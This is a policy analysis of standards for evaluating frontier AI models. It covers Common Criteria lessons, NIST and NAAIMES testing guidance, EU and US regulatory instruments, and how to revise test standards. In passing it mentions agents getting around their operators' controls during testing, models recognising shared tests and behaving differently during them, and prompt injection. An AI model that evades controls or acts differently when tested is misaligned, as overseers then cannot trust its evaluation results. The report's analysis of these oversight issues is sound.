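Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities. They found at least one recorded vulnerability for 362 of them, which is a lower bound. Products certified at higher levels had less severe flaws on average, with a correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, but hardly fewer of them (−0.02). The evaluation may not explain the link with severity, because a manufacturer that pays for a higher level may be more careful anyway. The analysis also leaves out smartcards, whose makers seldom use that database. Smartcards account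 for 72% of active certificates at level 4 or above, according to *Chain of trust* (2024), so these figures are weak evidence about the products that most often receive high levels.

Manufacturers also choose and pay the laboratories, so a strict laboratory may lose customers to a more lenient one. Critics often cite a certified device for entering card PINs, which researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal connection. An independently paid evaluator might also have missed this flaw, but would have had less incentive to end the search early.

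Better incentives would not have prevented every failure. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how some Infineon chips generated encryption keys. The flaw let an attacker work out a private key, yet evaluators had certified affected chips as resistant even to highly capable attackers. Estonia used such chips in identity cards that citizens could use to vote online. In June an Austrian company had sent EU governments a warning that named two other products, but the Estonian government learned that its cards were affected only in early September, shortly before local elections.

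Certificates often build on one another, for example when a card contains a certified chip. Janovsky and colleagues connected the ROCA vulnerability directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those 16, although some of these products may not have been vulnerable. The chips hadn't changed since their evaluation, but researchers had discovered an attack that the evaluators didn't know about.

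### The repairs and whether they helped

Some national bodies began to question the certification process around 2005. They concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit, and turned to profiles that specify a narrow set of features and the tests for each. International technical groups write these "collaborative" profiles, including one for network devices. In 2014 the US body also decided that evaluating whole operating systems was not worth the cost, and that it would test only specific features. The US scheme dropped assurance levels and now requires every product of a given type to meet the same profile exactly. A 2022 revision of the Common Criteria made this approach part of the standard.

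Manufacturers can now see the tests in advance, and buyers can compare two routers directly. But evaluators test each function alone, so they can miss flaws that appear when two functions interact. Patel also found that the tests cover less where testing is difficult. Evaluators can easily connect to a router and watch how it responds, but making the router start a connection in exactly the way a test requires is much harder. The certificate doesn't show which requirements received the weaker tests. This evidence is one person's account of work at a single laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and it includes no figures for how often such problems occur.

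European profiles still specify assurance levels, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). They allow deeper examination of a particular product but make products harder to compare.

Certificate maintenance rules let a manufacturer make minor changes without a new evaluation. The United States had such a programme by 2006, and international requirements were in place by 2012. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to say that it should be kept switched off. Several dismissed flaws as outside the scope of the evaluation, for reasons set out in an unpublished report. Maintenance makes small changes cheaper, but these examples show that it doesn't guarantee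 prompt repairs.

The EU established its own scheme based on the Common Criteria in February 2024, through Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/482. According to Patel, the scheme still ties a certificate to a named version, so the dilemma over security patches remains.

There is little evidence on whether the repairs made products safer. As of 2006, nobody had measured how effective even the original US programme was, partly because confidentiality agreements between laboratories and manufacturers made it hard to collect data on the flaws the laboratories found. Officials said that nearly every evaluation uncovered flaws, with two or three fixes on average. This suggests that evaluation improved products, but the figure comes from the people running the programme and doesn't account for flaws the evaluations missed.

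No published study appears to compare products certified before and after the reforms of the 2010s. Janovsky and colleagues found that more demanding requirements for independent testing correlated with less severe vulnerabilities (−0.29), but the correlation was slightly stronger for requirements on tracking a product's versions and components (−0.35). These data therefore don't show that replacing documents with tests was the decisive factor.

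### What a frontier standard could reuse

The Common Criteria has lasted since 1999 because it separates the general framework from the protection profiles. The framework defines the documents, the roles of the laboratory and the national body, and the basic tasks of an evaluation. When the old approach to testing failed, governments could write new profiles and the United States could drop assurance levels while keeping the framework. The Orange Book was harder to adapt because its classes were built around one idea of security.

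A frontier standard could use the same division. The framework would contain shared terms and reporting rules, while profiles would contain the tests for each risk, and experts would replace the profiles as models improve. This division alone would not ensure that the profiles are good or that experts replace them quickly. The standard also shouldn't let developers choose their own assumptions about attackers, because a developer might then evaluate its model as unrealistically as the laboratory evaluated the network camera.

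The router's tests are a much poorer guide, because they depend on a list of what the router should do. Evaluators can check twelve encryption methods one by one, but nobody can list everything a frontier model can do, because developers discover many of its abilities only after training. Patel notes that it isn't clear what a requirement should specify even for a classifier, a much simpler system that only sorts inputs into categories. Each retraining also creates a new version, so the certificate would go out of date even faster than a router's.

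Router tests can also be public, unlike many tests for dangerous capabilities. If a manufacturer designs its router to pass a published encryption test, customers get a router that encrypts properly.

Evaluators of routers share one difficulty with evaluators of AI models, because many security requirements are about what must not happen. When a router rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows only that the connection closed, not why. Patel recommends that manufacturers have their products report the reason for each refusal, a feature that engineers can build into a router and check. But an AI model that declines to attack a network may be unable to do it, may be following its training or may have recognised the test, and its explanation isn't reliable enough to establish which.

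## Early standards and government guidance for frontier models

Governments, companies and researchers have been writing guidance specifically for frontier models since about 2023. These documents, nearly all of them voluntary, are the best available evidence of what a standards committee could agree on now. The most detailed one on dangerous misuse comes from NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, and seems never to have got past its second draft.

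### NIST's guidelines on misuse

NIST published the first draft of its AI 800-1 guidelines in July 2024 and the second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January. The guidelines cover the deliberate use of a model to build weapons, attack computer networks or make abusive images. They don't cover accidents, so they leave out most of what the Code means by loss of control.

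The second draft has seven objectives, from identifying how someone might misuse a model to disclosing how the company manages that risk. Under these are 20 practices, each with recommendations and examples of documents that could show whether a company followed it. Some recommendations are more specific than anything in the Code:

- Before training a model, the company looks at "proxy models", which are similar models already in use, to forecast what the new one will be able to do.
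- It then writes threat profiles. Each describes an attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and which of those tasks the model would make easier.
- It can use cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but needs more precise ones if the cheap tests are worrying or inconclusive.
- If a red team attempts a harmless substitute for an attack, the substitute must be at least as easy as the real thing. Otherwise the team's failure would say little about whether real attackers would fail too.
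- If the red team has less time or skill than the likely attackers, the company should consider making up the difference, for example by splitting the task into smaller pieces.

A standards committee could turn several of these into requirements. The rule about substitutes is especially good, but applying it requires some idea of how hard the real attack is, and nobody can safely test that for biological weapons.

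NIST lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Before release, the company should document that the risk is within its own "risk tolerances". It should also consider a margin of safety, larger for severe or uncertain risks, but NIST doesn't suggest how large. Suppose one company, Alder, tolerates a model that lets one extra criminal gang in a hundred break into a hospital's network, while another, Birch, tolerates one in a thousand. If their identical models would help one gang in five hundred, Alder may release its model and Birch may not, even though both have followed the guidelines.

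To explain this caution, NIST calls the available approaches "still nascent" and lists seven challenges, including the difficulty of imitating real attackers and the lack of ways to judge safeguards under real conditions. It adds in a footnote that the state of the science may prevent companies from fully achieving some of the objectives.

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In response, NIST added an appendix on measurement and two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber attacks. It also expanded its guidance for developers of open models and for other businesses in the supply chain, such as cloud providers. It put more emphasis on marginal risk, although small increases in risk add up under the guidelines just as they do under company frameworks.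 The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says the changes include many of its recommendations. SIIA, a software industry trade association, had wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The footnote about the state of the science comes close to doing that.

Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The guidelines were based partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked five days after NIST released the second draft. Politics may therefore explain the lack of a final version better than scientific dispute does.

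### Why guides to testing came more easily

NIST continued its work on testing under the new government. In January 2026 it asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmarks that software can run and score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) built on this draft for the best-practice guide it published in July, about seven months after its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations.

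The NAAIMES guide is quite specific in places. An evaluator who rewrites a model's instructions until it does well on a set of questions, and then reports its score on those questions, will overstate what the model can do. The guide therefore recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70 to 80% of the total for adjusting the instructions, and 20 to 30% for the final result only.

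This works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions but would work badly for the 40 Cybench tasks in the network's own cyber exercise, because only 8 to 12 would remain for the final result. With ten tasks and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ±31 percentage points. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and leaves tests of agents to other guidance, but much of the evidence on cyber risk comes from small sets of difficult tasks.

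Evaluators could agree on such rules fairly quickly because they can demonstrate most mistakes to one another. For example, the three institutes that got different scores on school maths found the cause in their logs. Logs can't settle a disagreement about how many extra break-ins a society should accept. A company that adopts better test methods can also still release its model, whereas a limit on acceptable risk could stop the release. And NAAIMES excluded the interpretation of results from the guide, so its members could approve the text without agreeing on what any score means for safety.

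Even so, the choices in a testing guide affect how dangerous a model looks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that benchmarks measure average accuracy and neglect reliability. It reports tests of 14 models, with each task run five times, in which accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 but reliability improved only marginally.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their attempts at 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30. The second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt, independent of its other attempts.

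| After five attempts at each task | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved every time | 70 | About 17 (0.7^5 = 0.17) |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70 | Almost 100 (1 − 0.3^5 = 0.998) |

The two agents have the same average accuracy, but an employer would prefer the first, and a criminal who can keep trying would prefer the second. The Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement instead of a setting that evaluators choose mainly by cost. They are right, and for risk assessment a standard should also require evaluators to report the share of tasks solved at least once.

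NIST has since published or drafted several more documents on measurement. AI 800-3 applies a statistical model to benchmark results, and NIST found in a trial on 22 frontier models that this approach often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In August 2026 NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own purposes. Its flexibility suits the wide range of AI products, but two organisations that follow it will often design different tests, whereas a test-method standard is meant to have them run the same one.

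On 24 November NIST asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The draft may show how much evaluators can agree on when the test involves people as well as software.

Guidance on containing AI agents has also advanced. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. One is to confirm that the agents are contained before they resume work. The three US agencies could agree on this without first settling why agents misbehave. The same article mentions a NIST testbed, launched in July 2026, that evaluates models on data withheld from developers. This is one way for a public body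 to run tests it can't publish.

### Guidance from institutes, industry and China

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish easily updated technical guidance, such as that of AISI and the Frontier Model Forum, from independent proposals and from regional efforts by governments.

AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in early 2025. Under these principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, then describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and argues that all this is sufficient. A reviewer can easily see if a step is missing. But the developer sets the requirement in the first step, so a company can set a low requirement and meet it with modest safeguards.

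The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its technical reports cover capability assessments, thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments. They are useful for learning what the largest developers have in common, and the Forum can revise them without a vote by national standards bodies. However, they mostly record and explain the practices of the Forum's members, who have little reason to publish a common limit that one of them might soon exceed.

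Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted NIST's general framework for AI risk management to general-purpose models. Their profile, first published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, tells developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to use them when deciding whether to proceed. The profile is voluntary and, like the Code, lets developers choose the thresholds.

In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework that sets "red lines", which a model must not cross, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. Developers use these lines to sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The zones make results easy to communicate, but the two organisations had to choose where to draw the lines, and no evidence yet connects a yellow line on a benchmark with a particular amount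 of harm. The same year, the Cyberspace Administration of China supported a broader governance framework that also recognises loss of control as a risk, but neither document is a test-method standard.

International standards bodies have made less progress. Their main standards on AI risk and AI management, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, were not written with frontier models in mind. NIST is trying to speed up standard-setting with "zero drafts", texts it prepares with outside comments before a standards committee takes over. In 2025 it released an outline for a zero draft on AI testing, which it wants to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. But the outline describes a general framework for helping people choose tests that suit their own systems, so it would not specify how a laboratory should measure biological uplift.

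### From a British code to a European Standard

One document on AI security has already become a European Standard. The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, the third European standards organisation alongside CEN and CENELEC, turned it into a technical specification that spring. The national standards organisations then approved the finished standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI announced in January 2026.

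The whole process took about a year, compared with almost 41 months for EN 18286. ETSI's drafters had an easier task, because they started from a complete text on which the British government had already consulted, and they didn't have to satisfy a Commission request. The Commission hasn't cited EN 304 223 under the AI Act, so a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

The standard sets out 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. Developers must track their models and data, control access to them, check their suppliers, install security updates and watch for unusual behaviour. The standard also covers threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

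Most of these controls, like the Code's rules against theft, come from ordinary computer security, and an auditor can check them by examining the company. For example, an auditor can ask to see a developer's record of its models, and a second auditor would see the same record. A test for dangerous capabilities, however, requires predicting what strangers might do with the model, and two good evaluators can disagree about that.

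Drafters could also agree on security controls without agreeing on how much harm is acceptable. Hardly anyone defends leaving a known flaw unrepaired, and publishing a rule about access controls gives attackers little help. Security controls also serve the drafters' interests, because a company that protects its model from thieves is protecting its own property. A dangerous-capability test may instead lead to the conclusion that the company shouldn't sell the model.

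The consensus on EN 304 223 exists partly because the standard leaves difficult matters open. It requires developers to carry out testing as part of a security assessment but sets no pass mark. No known defence reliably stops prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads, so a standard can require developers to address the threat but can't specify a reliable defence. It is too early to know whether companies that follow the standard suffer fewer successful attacks.

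EN 304 223 could support the Article 55 duty to protect the model and its infrastructure. It would probably need stronger controls first, because it is a baseline for AI systems in general, and frontier models may attract far more capable thieves than ordinary chatbots do. It doesn't help with the duty to evaluate what the model can do, because even a perfectly protected model can give dangerous advice to a paying customer.

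### How California and New York refer to standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes companies' own frameworks enforceable. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they take account of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The framework must also describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they assess them.

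The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds set how severe the outcome would have to be, but not how probable it may be before a company has to hold a model back.

SB 53 therefore works without a finished standard, and a company can change its methods as the science improves. If Alder's framework requires ten attempts per trial and Alder makes only five, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But a company that promises fifty attempts takes on more legal risk than one that promises an "appropriate number", so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The reference to industry best practice doesn't fully correct this, because the companies that must follow the practice also do much to define it.

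New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, was amended to be close to California's law and requires a similar published framework. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Companies had reason to welcome this because they had no standard for predicting which risks a court would find unreasonable. However, the law now relies more on limits they set for themselves.

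The table compares the main documents.

| Document and author | Risks | Process or test | Threshold | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, NIST | Deliberate misuse | Process, with advice on tests | Each company's own tolerance | No, second draft |
| AI 800-2, NIST | None in particular | Running and reporting tests | None | No, draft of January 2026 |
| Best-practice guide, NAAIMES | None in particular | Running tests | None | No |
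| Safeguard principles, AISI | Misuse | Process | Set by the developer | No |
| Technical reports, Frontier Model Forum | Severe risks from frontier models | Both, mostly describing practice | No common limit | No |
| Profile, Berkeley researchers | Broad | Process | Set by the developer | No |
| Frontier framework, Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI | Misuse, loss of control and others | Both | Red and yellow lines | No |
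| EN 304 223, ETSI | Attacks on AI systems | Process and security controls | None for capabilities | No |
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risks | Process and disclosure | Set by the developer | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophic risks | Process and disclosure | Set by the developer | Yes, from January 2027 |

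## Codes, guidelines, process standards and ways to revise them

A committee that can't agree on a test for dangerous capabilities can still publish something. European law and standards practice allow several kinds of document, and most are quicker to write and easier to change than a harmonised standard. Most also give companies less legal protection.

### Seven instruments compared

The times below are typical, not limits.

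| Instrument | Authors | Time to produce | Effect under Article 55 | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC experts, at the Commission's request; national bodies vote | Three to six years | Presumption of conformity once cited | Review at least every five years; each new edition needs its own citation |
| Technical specification | The same committees, or ETSI's | Months to about two years | No presumption | Review within three years |
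| Workshop agreement | Whoever joins an open CEN or CENELEC workshop | About a year | No presumption | Lapses after three years unless renewed |
| ISO publicly available specification | An ISO committee, by majority vote | One to three years | No presumption | Lasts three years, renewable once; ISO then converts or withdraws it |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office | About a year | Providers may rely on it; no presumption | Review at least every two years |
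| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Months | Show how the Commission reads the Act | Whenever the Commission chooses |
| Common specification | The Commission, by a legal act | No record yet for frontier models | Presumption of conformity | The Commission amends it, and repeals it after citing a standard on the subject |

A company can still use the three provisional documents (the technical specification, the workshop agreement and the ISO specification) to show the AI Office that it followed published good practice. A workshop agreement does not need a vote by national bodies, so METR, AISI and a few developers could probably write one on containing AI agents within a year, as long as they let others join.

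A committee can later turn a provisional document into a full standard, as ETSI did with the British security code. This is currently harder for international documents. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief by Sweden's trade board, reports that nobody has provided a harmonised standard based on ISO or IEC work for citation since March 2024, while the two organisations are in litigation with the Commission. Starting at ISO would therefore be risky for a committee that wanted its standard to have legal effect in Europe soon.

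Guidelines are the quickest way to clarify a vague term. The AI Office could state in guidance next month that ten attempts are too few to represent a patient attacker. Alder would then know what the Office expects, although a court could still interpret the Act differently.

### Waiting for evidence from the Code

There is a good scientific case for the Commission's decision to learn from the Code before requesting standards. Companies' reports should show which evaluations give comparable results, and the AI Office can change the Code without a vote by national bodies.

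But the Code depends on companies' consent. According to the European Commission, signatories will be invited to sign each updated version, and they may withdraw at any time. If the AI Office added a demanding test, the companies it would hurt most could leave.

But leaving wouldn't free them from Article 55. The Commission expects a company outside the Code to explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. That comparison would show if the company had skipped the new test. The company might also face more requests for access to its models. This is a good reply as long as the AI Office has enough skilled staff to follow up.

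The reply doesn't solve the problem of delay. Bertuzzi's warning that legal certainty might not come before 2030 already looks optimistic, and without a request for standards, the Commission can't adopt common specifications instead. Waiting would be easier to defend if the AI Office announced what evidence would lead to a request, such as three laboratories getting similar results from the same cyber test.

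### Standardising the process and leaving the tests for later

Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, called AI standards "incomplete and immature" compared with those of similar industries. They cited a study by the Commission's research body that examined eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. Many AI standards covered governance and human control but were vague on technical matters, because methods for verifying machine learning were still developing.

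For general-purpose models, Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the standards bodies explore technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. They noted that standards often take more than five years to update, and they found no consensus among the leading companies' safety policies. Those policies now share an outline, which is roughly what a process standard needs, but their thresholds differ.

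*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes a more detailed design. General standards would set out the steps a company must take and the form of its evidence, while "profiles" for each sector would add the thresholds for passing. For example, a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A frontier model doesn't belong to one sector, so each of its profiles would have to cover a risk, such as cyber attack, much as each Common Criteria profile covers a type of product.

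Critics say that process standards reward paperwork. A company can document a weak evaluation perfectly, and in early Common Criteria evaluations vendors could produce a great deal of documentation without making their products harder to attack. Pouget and Zuhdi similarly complain that existing risk management standards tell organisations to decide what risk is acceptable but give no meaningful guidance on how.

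In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage thought the systemic-risk rules were mostly affordable. He estimated that, with one exception, a large company already taking reasonable precautions would need at most one additional programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. He was more worried that inefficient reporting would damage safety's reputation inside companies and distract people from the substance.

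Drafters can meet much of this objection by requiring evidence that outsiders can test. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that companies supply ready-made test environments so that others can rerun an evaluation, and that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between hardware set-ups. They also suggest that companies list the functions and interactions they haven't yet tested. If Alder handed over such an environment, an outside evaluator could raise the number of attempts from ten to fifty and see the result, which they couldn't learn from reading alone.

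Brundage suggests replacing some of the paperwork with visits by outside assessors, who could work at a company for a week every few months, with deep access, and write the compliance report themselves. They would get faster with practice, and the company's own staff could return to safety work. The report would depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, so the doubts about other embedded evaluators' independence apply to them too.

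Neither idea works as well for a step such as "consider who might attack", where a reviewer can do little but read the company's reasoning. The presumption of conformity should therefore be narrow. Every harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which links its clauses to the legal provisions they support. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely. The drafters of a frontier standard could use Annex Z to state that the standard covers how a company tests and reports, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

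### Requiring common tests soon

Supporters of early test methods can point out that developers choose their own tests until such methods exist. Bisconti and Galisai write that each company then has to invent its own proof, and each assessor has to judge evidence that is hard to compare. A Commission source quoted in ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026) adds the commercial argument that the United States and China aren't waiting for Europe to set standards.

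The Commission has written precise testing requirements before. Pouget and Zuhdi describe its common specification for medical tests that detect infections such as HIV. Companies know exactly what to do because the specification fixes the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts carry out the test, what they must record and the score the product has to reach.

The maker of an HIV test can try it on blood from people known to have the virus and people known not to. Evaluators of frontier models have no collection of models known to be safe or dangerous. The Commission could set the number of attempts on a practice network, but nobody could check whether the pass mark separated safe models from dangerous ones.

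A common test could instead be a minimum requirement. Each company would run it in addition to its own evaluations, and a good score would not be enough by itself to show that a model is safe. This argument is persuasive for cyber attacks, where rules for running tests largely exist and officials badly need comparable figures. It fails for tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, because models may recognise the shared test and behave differently during it.

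Pass marks also need someone with the authority to set them. Pouget and Zuhdi report that experts at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. They recommended that the Commission consider setting them. The consumer body ANEC likewise wants standardisation to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. Deciding how many extra break-ins Europeans should accept is political, and it would remain so if a standards committee made the decision instead of a developer.

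### How the code on AI-generated content treats an immature method

The EU has already had to write rules that account for a method that didn't work well enough, in this case marking AI output. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. In 2026 the AI Office finalised a separate code of practice on how to do this.

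The December 2025 first draft made forensic detection compulsory. Forensic tools look for traces of AI generation in the content itself, so they don't rely on a mark. According to the National Law Review, the final code makes them optional and acknowledges that they are not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

Signatories still have to attach digitally signed metadata, add an invisible watermark and offer the public a way to detect their content. A company may use a single technique instead if it can prove to the authorities that the technique is equally robust, reliable, effective and interoperable. The code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detection work across companies and allows four ways of doing it. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

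The drafters kept the immature method but made it optional. A standard for frontier AI could do the same, with compulsory rules for running cyber tests and optional tests of a model's tendencies. It could also state what evidence would make an optional test compulsory, so that researchers know what to aim for.

The comparison is limited because watermarks and metadata can largely replace forensic detection when companies cooperate. No mature method can similarly replace tests of a model's tendencies, although containment reduces the danger. Making a method optional also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Forensic detection would be most useful for fake images whose makers never added a watermark, which are probably the ones that matter most.

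### How documents change after publication

CEN and CENELEC review each standard at least every five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. That schedule suits products that change slowly, such as bicycle helmets. Between reviews, they can amend a few clauses, which takes less drafting than a full revision but still requires a vote by the national standards bodies.

Drafters can make revision easier by putting the parts that change quickly in an annex. However, an annex that contains requirements is legally part of the standard, like the main text, so changing it means changing the standard. An annex that only gives advice is easier to ignore.

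A register would be quicker still. The standard would require companies to use whatever tests appear on a list kept by, say, the AI Office. But the Commission would then give legal effect to tests it hadn't seen when it cited the standard. To avoid this, harmonised standards are expected to name a fixed edition of any other document that companies must follow.

The phrase "state of the art" can stay unchanged, but somebody has to decide each year what it means. Pouget and Zuhdi ask whether any method mature enough to meet the Commission's definition of the phrase reduces the risk enough. If none does, a company could meet the requirement and still do very little to reduce the risk.

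The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Brundage wanted quarterly updates, with companies allowed to follow a version up to one quarter old, because he thought slower updates would leave the text far behind the technology. He also wanted pressure to shorten the Code, such as a 50-page limit or a yearly requirement to justify certain rules or delete them. Quarterly changes would probably exhaust the companies and the AI Office, but a yearly check for tests that have stopped working seems manageable.

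Revising a harmonised standard also involves a legal step, because the Commission cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026. When CEN and CENELEC publish a better edition, it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it. Until then, the old edition normally keeps its presumption, so there is a legal advantage to using the worse test.

If a cited test turns out to be seriously flawed, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants this procedure to run more smoothly and existing harmonised standards to be simpler to revise. Both changes would matter more for frontier AI than for most products.

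### One revision of a two-part standard

Suppose the Commission has cited a standard on cyber evaluations. Its fixed clauses require companies to report how success changes with the number of attempts, check transcripts for cheating and let an outside laboratory rerun the test. Its annex describes 40 practice-network tasks, which the committee plans to replace every year.

New models soon solve 38 of the 40 tasks, so work begins on a second edition. Three laboratories run the old and new tasks on the same models to relate the scores. A model that solves 38 of the old tasks solves 20 of the new ones, and a weaker model that solves 30 of the old tasks solves 10 of the new ones. The second edition evidently leaves more room to tell strong models apart.

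The next table assumes that drafting each edition takes three months and that going from public enquiry to citation then takes about 51 weeks, as it did for EN 18286. Work on each later edition starts a year after the one before.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Work on the second edition begins |
| 3 | The draft goes to public enquiry |
| 12 | Work on the third edition begins |
| 15 | The Commission cites the second edition |
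| 27 | The Commission cites the third edition |

Between months 3 and 15, Alder uses the old tasks and keeps its presumption of conformity, even though nearly every new model scores about the same on them. Birch is more careful and prefers the new tasks, which give more information about its model, but it has to pay for a second evaluation on the old tasks to keep the presumption.

The yearly schedule also leaves tests in use when they are much older than a year. The second edition is about 15 months old when the Commission cites it and 27 months old when the third replaces it. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about ninefold in 15 months and 54-fold in 27 months.

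The committee could avoid most of this delay by taking the tasks out of the cited standard and putting criteria for choosing them in the fixed clauses:

- A laboratory has released or renewed the task set within the past year.
- Skilled people have completed every task, which shows that none is broken.
- The best available model fails at least a fifth of the tasks.
- Two laboratories have obtained similar results for the same model.

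In month 3 the laboratories publish the new tasks as a technical specification, or announce that the tasks are ready. Alder's old set no longer qualifies, because models fail only 5% of it. Both companies switch to the new set, and the Commission doesn't need to cite anything again, because the criteria haven't changed.

This arrangement also helps keep tasks secret. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed a legal guarantee of free access to harmonised standards through dedicated repositories. Anyone could then read the tasks in an annex, but a public laboratory could keep its tasks private while the criteria stayed public.

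Companies get less certainty in exchange. They would be presumed to have chosen and run a test in the required way, but if the AI Office thought the new tasks missed an important kind of attack, Alder would have to defend those tasks with evidence. The Commission might also reject the criteria for leaving too much choice. Numbers such as "a fifth" make that less likely, though the drafters would have to justify them and say what counts as "similar".

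The October proposal's provision for interim documents could shorten the gap in the table too, but whether Birch could rely on the new tasks from month 3 would depend on the final wording. The Commission could also ask other standards organisations to contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, which might bring in people who have run these tests. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, reports that standards bodies would have to publish a list of everyone involved in developing each standard. This would address part of the complaint about JTC 21's secrecy.

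Faster revision could exclude people who can't attend every meeting. ANEC warns that speed must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, and SBS asks for stronger representation of small businesses in its *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). Splitting the standard would help these groups if they focused on the fixed criteria, which change rarely, and left the yearly replacement of tasks to the laboratories. They would still need a way to object if the laboratories' choice of tasks began to determine which risks count.
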